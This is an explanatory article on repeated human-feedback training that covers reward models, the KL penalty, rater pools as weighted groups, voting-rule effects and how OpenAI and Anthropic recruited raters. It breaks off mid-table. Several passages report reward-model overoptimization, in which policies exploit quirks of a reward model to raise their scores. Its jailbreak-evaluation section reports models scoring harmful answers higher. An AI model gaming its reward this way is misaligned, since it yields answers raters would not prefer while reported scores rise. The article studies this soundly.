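# Rater Pools, Labeling Instructions and Base Models as Fixed Anchors in Continual Human-Feedback Training

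## How repeated human-feedback training works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models toward goals that people can recognize but cannot easily write down, such as a helpful answer or a tactful refusal. People repeatedly pick the better of two answers from a language model. Developers train a second model to predict those picks, then adjust the language model until it produces answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI said it had used RLHF to train ChatGPT when it released the chatbot in late 2022, and RLHF remains a standard stage in turning a text predictor into an assistant.

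Developers usually run the cycle more than once. People judge the new model's answers, the developer retrains on their judgments, and people then judge the next model's answers. Repeating the cycle can keep the model responsive to human opinion, but each round also depends on who compares the answers, what instructions they follow, and which pretrained model the developer starts with. Whether the feedback can change those choices depends on how the parts of the method are connected.

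### From comparisons to a score

Human-feedback training starts with a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next fragment of text. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which completes the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush and then continues with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Most developers therefore first use supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers, so that the model replies to a question instead of extending it.

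The next step is to collect preference comparisons. A rater (a person whom the developer pays or invites to judge outputs) sees a prompt with two or more answers and chooses one. Raters are asked for a choice rather than a mark out of ten because people have trouble giving consistent fine-grained numbers, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of RLHF to language models at OpenAI. Choices are noisy too. When the researchers themselves picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

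The reward model turns these choices into a number. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model whose last layer the developer replaces with one that outputs a single score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are the two answers, and $r(x,A)$ is the reward model's score for $A$. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to maximize the probability of the choices raters made.

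The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing, and a rater who finds both answers bad has no way to record that. The formula also has no term for who is judging. If half the raters firmly prefer $A$ and half firmly prefer $B$, the best-fitting difference is zero, the same as if every rater were indifferent.

### From a score to a policy

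The policy is the chat model in training. In the reinforcement learning stage it generates answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

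where $\pi$ is the policy, $D$ the collection of prompts, $y$ an answer that the policy generates, and $r(x,y)$ its score. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The second part is the KL penalty. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy as it was before this stage, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is zero when the two are identical. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

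Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's answers varied and within the range where the reward model's scores are still meaningful. In their writing-style tasks, they asked raters to judge style alone and also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Part of the standard for a good answer therefore came from the pretrained model rather than from the raters.

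Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, write out the policy that would solve this problem exactly. In the notation above it is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

with $Z(x)$ there only to make the probabilities sum to one. Each answer keeps its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. An answer that the reference model would never produce therefore stays at zero, however much raters would have liked it.

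The strength of this constraint in practice depends on $\beta$. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic set it to 0.001 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The divergence in their runs typically stayed below 100, so the penalty rarely reduced the reward by more than 0.1, and they suspected that it was unnecessary.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative since 2023, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It does this by rearranging the same solution, and the resulting formula still includes the reference model.

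### Human comparisons beside other rewards in 2026

Reward no longer comes only from people. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) separates RLHF from two other kinds of reinforcement learning for language models. One uses automatic checks, such as comparing a math answer with a known solution, and the other uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a second language model grades answers against. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), comparisons and rubrics are the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists. AI models can also make the comparisons, working from written principles. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent.

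Companies still pay people for feedback. Lambert reports that the leading labs treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies find that synthetic comparisons perform about as well. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' jobs and describes the model's training as aimed at the values in a written constitution. OpenAI's contractors rate and critique ChatGPT's answers, and a single project can include more than ten thousand of them, according to internal documents that Cox (2026) describes in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Cox reports that some contractors were fired for using AI to do this work, so some of the data recorded as human judgment presumably came from AI. The leading developers do not publish their complete training methods, and outsiders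 cannot tell what share of the reward still comes from people.

### Why developers train in rounds

A reward model is trained on a set of answers that raters have compared. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy toward answers that score higher than almost all of that set, and the reward model's scores for those answers are unreliable because it was trained on few like them.

Bai and colleagues demonstrated the problem by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy against the first reward model and checked its answers with the second. The two sets of scores agreed closely for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, after which the first reward model's scores were higher. The policy was now raising its score by exploiting quirks of the first reward model, and raters would not necessarily have liked its answers any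 better.

The remedy is to collect comparisons on the newer answers and retrain. Each cycle of collecting judgments, updating the reward model and updating the policy is called a round. Ziegler and colleagues tried a version of this in 2019, fitting the reward model once at the start and 19 more times as the policy improved. On a summarization task, raters preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's outputs. On the style tasks, the newer data made no real difference, perhaps because those tasks needed little data.

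In the best-known early example with a general assistant, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a procedure they called "iterated online" training in 2022. They trained the best policy they could, had raters compare its answers, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and new policies on the mixture. They updated the models roughly once a week for about five weeks. Because reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of a policy's answers, they showed raters answers from several versions of the policy at once.

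The raters worked on two tasks. For helpfulness they asked the model for assistance and chose the more helpful and honest answer. For red-teaming they tried to provoke harmful output and chose the more harmful answer. The comparisons came in three batches:

| Batch | Where the answers came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | An early assistant, before any RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
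| Rejection sampling | The early assistant's best answers out of several (most often 16), as scored by a reward model trained on the base batch | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | RLHF policies, refreshed about weekly | 22,000 | None |

The fresh comparisons helped. To rule out the amount of data as the explanation, Bai and colleagues trained two policies on helpfulness data alone, one on the 44,000 base comparisons and one on an equal number drawn evenly from all three batches. Raters clearly preferred the second. A third of that mixture came from rejection sampling, so the result supports including better answers in general, not the weekly rounds by themselves. The comparisons also became harder to predict as the answers improved. The final reward model matched raters' choices 74% of the time on the base batch, 70% on the rejection-sampling batch and 67% on the online batch.

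As the last column of the table shows, the weekly rounds added no new judgments about harm. The final reward model's only training data on harm came from 44,000 earlier comparisons, 42,000 of which were of answers from the first assistant.

The online rounds collected new data for helpfulness but not for harm, even though the harm training also had problems. Earlier in the project, many policies had started giving the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy at any sign of displeasure. Their scores on red-teaming prompts had reached the upper tail of the harm data, where there were few examples. The online rounds were meant to fix the same kind of shortage for helpfulness. For harm, Bai and colleagues instead trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which they considered a partial fix, and left the collection of better harm data to future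 work. "Updated weekly with fresh human feedback" accurately describes this system, but someone who heard only that would probably assume the harm data was updated too.

### Which choices the feedback can reach

Each round brings new prompts, new answers from a newer policy, and new judgments of those answers. The reward model and the policy change as a result, but the rater pool, the labeling instructions, and the base model may stay the same. The rater pool is all the raters whose judgments enter the training run, along with the share of judgments each contributes. The labeling instructions are the written rules and examples that raters use to decide what to reward.

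The formal description of repeated RLHF in Dong and colleagues shows the same split. The policies and the dataset carry an index for the round, but the prompt distribution and the "preference oracle" do not. The oracle is a function that returns the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another. It covers both who the raters are and what instructions they follow, and it is treated as fixed. It was also fixed in the team's own experiments. Because human raters cost too much, the team used a model it had trained beforehand on public comparison datasets to judge the answers.

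A fixed anchor is a choice that shapes the aim of training and that the feedback collected in the rounds cannot change. One can test for this by imagining that the developer's procedure stays the same but the raters answer in some other pattern, even with every answer reversed. If any such pattern would have changed it, the choice is not a fixed anchor.

Reversing the raters' comparisons would change the reward model's parameters, so those parameters are not a fixed anchor. The base model in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments is one, because raters' preferences among summaries could not change which network was used. At each of the 19 retrainings, the researchers discarded the previous reward model and started again from the same pretrained network with a new final layer.

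The question that Anthropic asked its red-teaming raters was also a fixed anchor, because the raters' choices could not change its wording. It asked them to pick the more harmful of two answers. Bai and colleagues later regretted this because the data showed little about what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. A rater who noticed the problem at the time could still only pick one of the two answers.

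Whether some choices count as fixed anchors depends on the setup. The reference model for the KL penalty is a fixed anchor if the developer uses the same one in every round. If the developer resets it to the latest policy each round, feedback changes it, though the first reference model still influences everything after it. Whether prompts are fixed also depends on the developer. Anthropic's raters wrote many of the prompts themselves, so they had some say over the topics, but raters have no say when the developer draws prompts from an unchanging list.

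An anchor is "fixed" here if the training loop does not change it, though the developer still can. Anthropic's rater pool changed during the project because the researchers recruited some people and banned others, which they could do regardless of the comparison results. A developer who replaces the raters, rewrites the instructions or adopts a newer base model also changes an anchor from outside the loop, and the raters' choices control the new anchor no more than they controlled the old one. The developer may well have studied the feedback before deciding, but could also have disregarded it, and the training procedure would run the same way.

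A rater pool can also stay the same without being a fixed anchor. Suppose a company automatically drops any rater who disagrees with the others too often. The comparisons then determine who stays in the pool, even in a year when nobody crosses the threshold and the pool doesn't change. The fixed anchor in this case is the rule for dropping raters.

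## What another round of feedback can and cannot change

Human-feedback training can be responsive by learning more about raters' existing preferences, following raters who change their minds, or changing whose judgment counts. Ordinary rounds, in which the same pool applies the same instructions to newer answers, are good at learning more about existing preferences and can also pick up changes of mind, though often slowly. They cannot change whose judgment counts, because choosing between two answers doesn't alter how many judgments the developer collects from each kind of rater.

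### The pool as a weighted sum

Suppose a rater pool contains groups that tend to judge differently. The probability that a judgment from this pool favors answer A over answer B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sum_g w_g\, p_g$$

where $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the judgments and $p_g$ is the probability that a member of the group prefers A under the instructions given. The shares add up to one. They count judgments, not people, so ten raters who each make a thousand comparisons weigh as much as a thousand raters who each make ten.

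Suppose a rater pool has two groups. Group 1 supplies 70% of the judgments and prefers A to B with probability 0.8. Group 2 supplies the other 30% and prefers A with probability 0.2. The pool then prefers A with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. A reward model that fits these judgments perfectly scores A above B by ln(0.62/0.38), or 0.49 points, the gap at which the Bradley-Terry formula gives 0.62.

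If the developer collects 1,000 independent judgments, the estimate of the pool's preference has a standard error of 0.015. Collecting 100,000 reduces the standard error to 0.0015, but the pool's preference is still 0.62.

If both groups shift by 0.1 toward B, the pool's probability of favoring A falls to 0.52, and new judgments will reflect the shift. But Group 2 alone cannot change that probability much. Even if all its members always preferred B, the pool would still favor A with probability 0.56.

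Giving the two groups equal weight brings the figure to 0.50 without anyone changing an opinion. To do this, the developer has to recruit more people from group 2, give them more work, or count their judgments more heavily in training. Raters cannot change the groups' weights by choosing A or B unless the developer has already made the weights depend on those choices, for example with a rule that drops raters who disagree too often.

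The developer cannot determine the right weights from the comparisons either. A pool figure of 0.62 would also result from two equal groups that prefer A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.44. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) studies a more general case, in which each group consists of the people who share a favorite answer. In that case, comparisons set an upper limit on each group's share of the population but do not identify the share. Records of who made each judgment would reveal the shares in the pool, but the developer would still have to decide what the shares should be.

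### How a 62% majority becomes a 99% answer

A policy trained on these scores will not usually choose A 62% of the time. Dividing the formula for the ideal policy's probability of A by the same formula for B gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi^*(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,A)-r(x,B))/\beta}$$

A given score gap has more effect when the KL coefficient $\beta$ is smaller, and the effect is large at realistic values of $\beta$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization.

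If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, a coefficient of 0.1 multiplies the gap of 0.49 by ten, and the policy chooses A over B 99.3% of the time. With a coefficient of 0.5, it chooses A 73% of the time. The table shows how the changes in the example affect the policy, using a coefficient of 0.1 and even starting odds.

| Change to the pool | Pool's preference for A | Score gap | Policy's choice of A |
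|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.49 | 99.3% |
| 100 times as many judgments | 0.62 | 0.49 | 99.3% |
| Group 2 always prefers B | 0.56 | 0.24 | 92% |
| Both groups shift 0.1 toward B | 0.52 | 0.08 | 69% |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |

Without a KL penalty, the policy would give the top-scoring answer every time, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains. An answer preferred by only 51% of raters could then become the only one the policy gives. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call it preference collapse when the policy ignores minority preferences almost entirely. This may partly explain why a 2022 OpenAI model gave near-unanimous answers to opinion surveys.

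The reference model can also reverse the majority's preference. Suppose its starting odds are 4 to 1 against A and the coefficient is 0.5. The policy then chooses A only 40% of the time, although most judgments favor A and the reward model scores it higher. At this coefficient, the policy chooses A less than half the time whenever the reference model's odds against A are worse than about 2.7 to 1. At a coefficient of 0.1, those odds would have to be worse than about 134 to 1.

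Odds like that are not rare between individual texts. When Xiao and colleagues compared pairs of answers in experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model very often gave one answer nearly all of the probability. They suspect that length is a cause, because a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its fragments, so longer texts tend to be much less probable. The odds between two kinds of answer, each with many possible wordings, may be less extreme.

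This influence remains after more feedback, even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty that makes the policy's probabilities match the reward model's. In the example, the policy would then choose A 62% of the time. They used a modified version that keeps the text fluent, and it reduced the mismatch by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B. The 62% would still depend on the 70–30 split of judgments, so the penalty protects the minority view only in proportion to the weight the developer gave it.

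Matching the split is not always desirable. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers. For a factual question, turning a modest majority into a near-certain answer may be right if the majority is correct. The case for doing this is weaker for a question of taste or politics.

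### Three answers and the Borda count

With more than two answers, the result also depends on how the reward model combines the groups' judgments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", which is anything that affects a judgment but is not part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They prove that a standard reward model, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that in their version ranks each answer by its average probability of beating the others.

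Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them as B, C, A. Each cell below gives the share of raters who prefer the row's answer to the column's.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.40 | – | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.00 | – | 0.20 |

Raters prefer A to both B and C by 60 to 40, but B has the higher average win rate because every rater prefers it to C. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put B about 0.3 points above A. With a KL coefficient of 0.1 and a starting model equally likely to produce A and B, the optimal policy would produce B about 20 times as often as A, even though most raters prefer A.

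A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option head-to-head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the tendency to pass over such options among the Borda count's known violations of voting principles. There is still a case for B, because it is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of 40% of the raters. The problem is that developers who fit a standard reward model have picked a voting rule, probably without meaning to.

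Raters who understood the rule could gain influence by misreporting their preferences, even though their share of the judgments would stay the same. If the 60% group falsely reported that they preferred C to B, B's average would fall to 0.40 and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn of this incentive to misreport.

The example also makes it harder to say that the target stays unchanged. Suppose the policy stops producing C because C scores so low. New comparisons will then include only A and B, and a reward model trained only on those would rank A first. This reverses the earlier ranking, although no rater has changed their mind and no group's opinions count for more than before. Elections usually have a fixed list of candidates, but in RLHF, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes, the model changes while the developer is collecting the data.

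Comparisons also leave out how much an answer matters to each person. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority gains slightly, but the students who need the grant lose a great deal. Asking the same customers again would produce the same result. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always rank answers correctly by average benefit using comparisons like these, even with an unlimited number.

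Hidden context includes the question that raters were answering. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. They trained one reward model on each kind and a third on both, then gave them pairs of harmful and safe answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into producing harmful content. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of the prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7%, and the combined model for 25.1%.

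They then trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. Judging answers by the bottom of the range cut the best result to 13.4%, with a small loss of accuracy about helpfulness. This gives more influence to whichever standard an answer meets least well, so the developer changes whose judgment counts by choosing how to read the scores.

### One unchanging judge in theory and simulation

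Theoretical work on repeated RLHF mostly concerns learning more about a fixed target. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) assume that all the comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a single "ground-truth reward function". Under that assumption, they prove that a developer can benefit from choosing new answers to compare as training proceeds. They keep the initial model as the reference in every round.

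Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, drop the assumption that a single score explains every choice. They point out that a population's combined preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, which no set of scores can represent. Like Dong and colleagues, they replace the reward function with a preference oracle. They seek a policy that no rival policy beats.

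In the three-answer example, this aim would favor A if the KL penalty were weak, while a standard reward model favors B. The raters and their shares are identical in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the developer's choice of objective. But both the oracle of Ye and colleagues and the reward function of Xiong and colleagues stay fixed between rounds, which in the weighted sum means that every $w_g$ and $p_g$ is constant. A theorem about how quickly a policy approaches its target needs some such assumption, but it does not establish whether the target suits the people who will use the model.

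Simulations often make the same assumption. A large "gold" reward model stands in for the raters, and researchers train a smaller reward model on its choices. They can then compare the policy's score from the small model with its "true" score from the gold model at any point in training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces this setup to work by Gao and colleagues in 2023.

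Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used this arrangement to study whether repeated rounds prevent overoptimization, in which a policy exploits a reward model's quirks. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model chose one answer from each pair, and the researchers trained a new reward model and a new policy. The gold model stayed the same in every round, and each new reward model started from the same base model.

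Repeated rounds helped considerably. Policies that moved far enough from their starting point had negative gold scores after one round, but policies at similar distances kept positive scores after four. The gap between the small reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed with each round, although most methods gained little after the third. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth round in every design tested.

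Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. Restarting the policy from the supervised fine-tuned model each round was the most reliable option, though it gave up some flexibility. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's policy, a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model often could not recover, even with a better reward model.

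These results are good evidence that more rounds of feedback can bring a policy closer to the preferences of a single, fixed judge. The experiment used one fixed gold model as its only judge, so it could not test whether more rounds make a policy follow raters whose preferences change, or whether they alter how much weight each rater gets.

Another round of feedback may not improve a model, even when the standard for judging its answers stays the same. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyzes a training loop in which the true quality of each answer is fixed. The policy finds answers that the reward model overrates, and those answers then make up much of the next round's training data. Gauthier and colleagues show that retraining can reinforce the reward model's mistake, even when the new judgments are honest. Their small-scale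 experiments suggest that this is especially likely when the reward model is too simple to represent the true quality.

The standard procedure misses this because it updates the policy as though the reward model would never change. The proposed remedy is an extra penalty that accounts for how the policy's current answers will shift the next reward model. It prevented the collapse in controlled experiments and in a training run with Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. The penalty helps the policy aim at the fixed target but does not change the target.

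### When raters change their minds

Raters may change their judgments over months or years, and new comparisons can record the change. Whether the model changes too depends on what the developer does with the old comparisons. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that RLHF and DPO both assume stable preferences. Both therefore treat a judgment from two years ago and a contrary one from yesterday as noisy readings of the same opinion.

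Suppose a developer has run four rounds of equal size with the 70–30 pool, and both groups shifted 0.1 toward B before the last one. The current pool figure is 0.52, but the average over all four rounds is 0.595. With a KL coefficient of 0.1 and even starting odds, a policy trained on all four rounds would choose A 98% of the time, compared with 69% for one trained on only the latest round. Training on all the data was the best strategy in the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, where the judge never changed, but it ties the model to raters' old views when those views change.

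*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect with simulated raters. It spread 10,000 comparisons over 100 time steps, with one reward model making the choices before a set date and another making them afterward. It then tested whether trained language models could predict the second reward model's choices.

When the switch came late and reversed most of the choices, standard DPO learned the old preferences, because most of the data still reflected them. It was as much as 20% less accurate than a modified version that gives older comparisons less weight. When the switch affected 70% of the choices or fewer, the two methods performed about equally well, so standard DPO can tolerate a fair amount of change.

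The modified method multiplies a comparison's influence by a constant slightly below one for each time step that has passed. At 0.95, the value in this experiment, a comparison loses half its influence in about 14 steps. The theoretical error bound that Son and colleagues derive for changing preferences shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, while bounds for stable preferences typically shrink with the square root. At those rates, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data when preferences change, compared with four times when they are stable.

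The developer also has to decide how quickly to reduce the weight of old judgments, and the comparisons do not determine the right rate. Reducing it quickly favors raters' current opinions, including passing moods, while reducing it slowly favors opinions they may have abandoned for good reasons. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that when preferences can change, the goal of alignment is not fully determined until someone decides which preferences should count.

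Another experiment by Son and colleagues shows that a change in whose judgment counts can look like a change of mind. Using survey data from several countries, they simulated gradual drift by moving from American answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Discounting older data again helped, raising accuracy to above 60% from around 55% with the standard methods. But no individual in the simulation changed an opinion. In the weighted sum, $w_g$ moved from one country to another while every $p_g$ stayed the same. The method could follow the move because the researchers had included the other country's answers in the data. A developer that kept asking only Americans would have had no Brazilian answers to give more weight to, however many rounds it ran.

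## Who the raters are and what changes when they change

Recruitment sets each group's share of the judgments, $w_g$ in the weighted sum, usually through a series of filters. The developer chooses a country and a hiring platform, tests the applicants, keeps some of them, and lets those who remain do very different amounts of work. Anyone removed by a filter has a weight of zero.

### Two rater pools from 2022

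Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI recruited the roughly 40 contractors whose judgments trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors came from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. OpenAI gave applicants a screening test because it wanted raters who would notice harmful text and understand how it affects different groups.

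The researchers first labeled a set of texts for sensitive content, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, and compared each applicant's labels with their own. They did the same with rankings of model answers. The soft cutoff was 75% agreement. Applicants also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded out of 7, with a soft cutoff of 6. Finally, applicants listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used these answers to look for a range of backgrounds.

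This test selected for careful reading, but probably also for certain opinions. An applicant who disagreed with the researchers about what counts as toxic or political was less likely to get the job, however carefully they read. The researchers' views could therefore influence the reward model before anyone had compared two answers for training. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they trained toward the preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves, and do not claim that these are the right people to ask.

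Anthropic used different filters for its 2022 assistant. Bai and colleagues invited US-based workers with the "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. They had also tried international workers and MTurk's general workforce, but the data looked considerably worse in spot checks. They did not study the difference systematically, so the decision to exclude workers outside the United States from the MTurk part of the pool rested on an informal impression.

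About 20 of the MTurk workers had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations and kept the people whose writing was sophisticated and varied, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges. These workers and recruits from Upwork formed a group of about 30 "select" workers, roughly half from each platform. The MTurk workers still usually supplied 80–85% of the group's weekly comparisons. MTurk paid by the task and Upwork by the hour, so the MTurk workers had a reason to work faster.

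Anthropic did not screen workers for agreement. When the researchers later judged about 320 of the comparisons themselves, their choices matched the workers' about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suspected that this sample was harder than the rest of the data.

If 20 people produce 80% of the data, each has an average share of 4%. In the earlier example with two groups, moving 20 percentage points of weight from one group to the other lowered how often the policy chose answer A from 99.3% to 50%. Replacing five of these 20 people could have the same effect. Most real groups disagree less sharply than the two in the example, but readers can infer little about a pool's judgments from a list of its members without each member's share of the work.

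Both companies surveyed their raters anonymously. The percentages below describe the people who answered, not the judgments they supplied.

| | InstructGPT contractors | Anthropic's select workers | Anthropic's other MTurk workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 19 | 28 | 115 |
| Women | 44% | 46% | 52% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% | 25% |
| 55 or older | 5% | 0% | 16% |
| White | 32% | 68% | 82% |
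| University degree | 89% | 71% | 64% |

The most common nationalities among the InstructGPT contractors were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, and American, at 17%. These percentages work out to only four, four and three people.

Anthropic's select workers regularly received the high-priority tasks, while the other group mainly did red-teaming. The judgments about harm therefore came partly from an older and whiter group than the one that did most of the helpfulness work.

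Bai and colleagues warn that their rater pool was "not held fixed" during the project, and they expected that its quality had improved. This complicates their evidence for weekly retraining, because some of the improvement in the later models could have come from better raters rather than fresher answers.

### Who does the work now

The pools can be far larger now, with more than ten thousand contractors on a single OpenAI project. Lambert describes a large industry of companies that sell RLHF and related training as a service. One person's taste matters less in a pool of thousands if the work is spread fairly evenly. But a larger pool can still leave out the same people if all the contractors come through the same few platforms and pass the same test.

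Data companies now also hire programmers, doctors, lawyers and scientists to judge answers in their own fields, because an untrained person often cannot tell a correct diagnosis or proof from one that is only plausible. OpenAI was already telling its contractors in 2022 to skip answers they lacked the expertise to judge, which left those prompts to people who had it.

Hiring specialists improves the ratings on questions with a correct answer, whatever the specialists' politics. The effect is less clear if the same people also judge tone, tact or political balance. Selecting for professional training also selects for education and income, and often for age, so a developer that hires doctors for their medical knowledge also gets doctors' views on everything else they rate. The developer could avoid this by using separate pools for different kinds of prompts.

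Outsiders can seldom check whether developers do so, and even if they knew the number of raters, they would not know how the work was divided. The two papers from 2022 are still among the more detailed public accounts of the raters for a well-known assistant.

### Old datasets keep old pools in use

Many researchers download comparisons that someone else collected, such as the helpfulness data that Anthropic released in 2022, instead of recruiting raters. When a model trained on such data replaces the raters in every round, as in Dong and colleagues' experiments, it keeps ranking new answers by the original raters' preferences, even though those raters never saw the answers.

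A reused dataset also reflects when and how it was collected. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models and score their answers. They collected all the data between November 22 and December 22, 2023. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, were instructed to answer in 50 words or fewer. A developer who trains on PRISM today is using opinions about short answers from three-year-old models.

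A developer could correct for an old pool's makeup by giving more weight to judgments from underrepresented groups, but only if it knows who made each judgment. Anthropic's and OpenAI's demographic surveys were anonymous, so nobody can use them to find, for example, the comparisons made by raters over 50. PRISM is unusual because it links every score to a profile of the person who gave it.

Even such records cannot make up for people missing from the rater pool. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tried to assemble a panel from PRISM's raters that resembled the adult population of the United States in age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. They allowed each group's share to be off by a tenth, but the largest panel they could draw from 1,394 people that met all the targets had 145 members. PRISM also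 includes only people who speak English, so no weighting scheme can recover the views of those who do not.

### Replacing individuals and replacing groups

Replacing individual raters with others recruited in the same way made little difference in OpenAI's tests. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second set of contractors from the same suppliers, without the screening test, who preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did. The researchers also divided the original contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

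These results show that InstructGPT hadn't just learned the quirks of particular people, but they are weak evidence that who is in the pool doesn't matter. The second set of raters came from the same suppliers, and the five groups had all passed the same test. The comparison with GPT-3 was also easy. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model 85% of the time, and people with quite different values can agree that an answer that follows the instruction is better than one that doesn't.

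In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made a larger change by replacing whole groups of raters. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, an online platform for study participants. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender, using a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The answers came from a small model with no safety training, so that participants would see plenty of objectionable text.

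The researchers then trained separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. They used equal amounts of data from the two groups in each pair and repeated the experiment with seven base models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the results. The table compares the gaps between the raters with the gaps between the models.

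| Groups compared | Quality rated | How the groups' ratings differed | How the trained models differed |
|---|---|---|---|
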